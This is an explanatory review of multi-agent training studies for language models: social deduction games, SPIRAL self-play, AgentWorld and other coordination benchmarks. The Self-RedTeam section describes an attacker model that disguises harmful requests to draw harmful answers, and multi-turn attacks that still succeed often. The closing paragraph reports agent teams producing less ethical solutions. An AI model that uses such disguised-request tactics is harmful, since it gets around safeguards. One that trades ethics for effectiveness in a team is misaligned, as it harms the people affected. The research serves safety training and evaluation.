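He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested how much it matters which players are learning. In their games, four to six players form two teams with hidden identities. The majority tries to identify the minority through discussion and voting, while the minority tries to avoid detection. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers vote on whom to execute, and two werewolves pose as villagers.

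The learner was Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It first imitated winning players, which raised its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B from 33.3% to 56.7% on three training games. It then trained with GRPO on wins and losses, with a small penalty for invalid moves. The researchers tested it on those games and on three others that it had not trained on. They compared three ways of training:

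- In single-seat training, the learner controlled one player. Frozen copies of the imitation model played its teammates, and Gemma played the other team.
- In whole-team training, the learner controlled every player on its team against Gemma.
- In self-play, it controlled both teams.

The other players were therefore fixed in single-seat training. In whole-team training, the learner's teammates changed along with it, and in self-play its opponents did too. At test time, the learner always controlled a whole team against Gemma.

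| | Single seat | Whole team | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early win rate, training games | 68.1% (step 40) | 67.5% (step 60) | 68.6% (step 40) |
| Later win rate, training games | 81.1% (step 180) | 80.3% (step 180) | Collapsed near step 90 |
| Win rate, new games | 54.4% (step 180) | 46.7% (step 120) | 42.8% (step 40) |

All three methods improved at a similar pace at first, even though self-play training never included Gemma. The self-play model then began producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. Whole-team training kept up on the training games but levelled off at about 47% on new ones.

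He and colleagues conclude that single-seat training gives the strongest and most stable gains. The evidence for stability is good, since the main run, a repeat and ten lighter runs all finished without collapsing. The advantage on new games is much less certain. The repeat reached 51.4% at step 60 but fell to 38.1% by step 180, slightly below the imitation model's 39.7%. The ten lighter runs averaged 45.8%, about the same as whole-team training. The 54.4% is from the main run's checkpoint that scored best on the new games, and by step 240 that run had fallen to 44.7% while still improving on the training games.

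The comparison also does not isolate non-stationarity. Whole-team training gives several players the same win or loss, which makes credit assignment harder, and it includes more of the learner's own turns in each game. Either difference could have affected the results.

### What the players learned

Only the majority's gains carried over to a new opponent. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training, the majority's win rate rose from 40.8% after imitation to 57.2% after reinforcement learning. The hidden side's win rate against Qwen stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. The hidden side's tactics for avoiding detection were apparently fitted to Gemma.

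The majority learned to share information and vote together. In Werewolves, the share of rounds in which all the villagers voted for the same player rose from 35% to 64%. Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, a villager accused two players of targeting Shirley, and the other villagers, including Shirley herself, repeated the accusation word for word. They voted out a werewolf and won.

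Longer training made some habits worse. In Resistance, one of the new games, spies win by secretly sabotaging missions. At step 180, they sabotaged 98% of missions and won 52 of 60 games, but at step 240 they sabotaged 60% and won only 27. Training with a fixed set of co-players was therefore stable, but the learner still overfit to its training games.

### Why self-play did better in another study

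*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that self-play was better than training against fixed opponents. One model played both sides of three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. The main aim was to test whether this would improve its reasoning outside the games. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%.

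The learner's performance collapsed when it trained against random opponents. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but progress levelled off once the learner found strategies that exploited the model. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, it won 51% to 52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, so the opponent stayed about as hard to beat.

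Self-play was stable only with a separate baseline for each role. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, with rewards of 1 and −1, its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. Subtracting these averages as baselines leaves an advantage of 0.8 when the first player wins and 1.2 when the second player wins. Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

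He and colleagues also calculated each team's advantages separately, so separate baselines do not explain why self-play collapsed in the social games. The strength of the fixed opponent is a more likely reason for the different results. A learner that loses every game always gets the same reward, so it has no better and worse outcomes to compare. The SPIRAL learner faced this problem early on against Gemini. The social-games learner was already winning 56.7% of its games against Gemma when reinforcement learning began, so it had less need for self-play to provide an evenly matched opponent.

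SPIRAL's players had only an opponent, while players in the social games also had teammates, with whom they could develop conventions that work only among copies of one model. The main results also measure different things. SPIRAL's learner could get better at reasoning without getting better at playing against strangers.

Neither study tested these explanations, and the two also used different models and training methods. They agree, however, that training against one fixed opponent can produce tactics that work mainly against that opponent.

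### Training an attacker and a defender together

Safety training has a similar problem. Developers often collect prompts that make a model produce harmful answers, then train the model to refuse them, but attackers can go on to find new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead train both sides at once in a method called Self-RedTeam:

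1. The model, acting as the attacker, rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or rewrites a harmless request to make it look dangerous.
2. The same model answers as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A separate model judges whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns reward for avoiding harm and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker earns the opposite, plus smaller rewards such as one for keeping the original intent.

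The harmless requests stop the defender from succeeding by refusing everything.

Training both sides produced more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but when both sides trained, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The defenders also became safer. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before this training, 50.5% when only the defender trained, and 37.2% when both sides did. Both trained versions also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

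The researchers prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, as scored by the judge. If a prompt led to an answer with a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the defender could then do better by refusing, which the proof assumes scores zero. The proof covers only an exact equilibrium of the zero-sum game, without the extra rewards used in practice.

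The trained models were clearly not at that equilibrium, because an attack method that plans over several turns still succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 66% of the time, down from 76%. That method and the two others in the same test search for better prompts but do not train a new attacker against the finished defender. In the Go experiments, attackers trained in this way found weaknesses that earlier attacks had missed.

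### Teams of models that are not being trained

Most studies of teamwork between language models use trained models whose weights stay fixed during the task. These studies can reveal coordination failures, but they do not test the effects of non-stationarity caused by learning. An agent's behaviour may change as it reads new messages, but its rule for responding to them stays the same. Its partners cannot see its memory, so the problem they face is partial observability.

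*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, with limits of 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, miners collect ore, a smelter turns it into iron bars, and smiths make weapons from the bars. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and can coordinate only through chat.

Of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These are small or older models, so the scores do not show what the best current models can do.

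Sending more messages did not always help. GPT-5 Mini sent about 44 messages per task and Gemini only 11. But when the researchers turned off communication, Gemini's success rate fell to 22.9%. A shared plan written by people did not help the silent agents, which completed 17.6% of the tasks. The researchers suggest that agents with a fixed plan got stuck when a teammate fell behind, because they could not revise it together.

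Letting one agent read every message and direct the others raised success to 60%, but the gain could be just two tasks. The ordinary team completed 54.3% of a 35-task subset, and the percentages in these comparisons match whole numbers of tasks out of about 35.

Shu and colleagues also report that less than a third of Gemini's actions contributed to success, but they counted every action in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks Gemini completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

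Larger models have shown similar weaknesses. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a survival game where agents sometimes have to act together or one after another. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward without any training on the game, while multi-agent reinforcement learning needed a billion training steps to reach 17.6%. Gemini's score fell to 5.3% when agents could not communicate. GPT-5.4 did well on ordinary tasks but earned only 4.2% of the coordination reward.

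The same study also included teams that mixed different models, a setup similar to cross-play. All six mixed teams earned less coordination reward than their members averaged in teams of identical models, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, although five of the six earned more from ordinary tasks. Pretraining on similar text evidently did not give the models fully compatible ways of working together.

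Two capable agents can perform worse together than one does alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes CooperBench, a study in which the best coding agents tested lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published eight experiments with groups of Claude models in August 2026. It warned that harmless quirks in individual agents could combine into system-wide failures. In one experiment, described in *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), three identical copies of Claude received contradictory tasks on a shared server. In another, the researchers asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups had to organise themselves, some received suggested teams, and others had one agent as chief executive. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, coordination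 became much harder when agents depended on each other's work.

In a separate 2026 study, Anthropic gave business problems to a simulated consultancy and programming work to a simulated software team, each made up of agents in different roles. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's, but less ethical. Neither the teams' success rate nor a test of one agent working alone would have revealed this problem.
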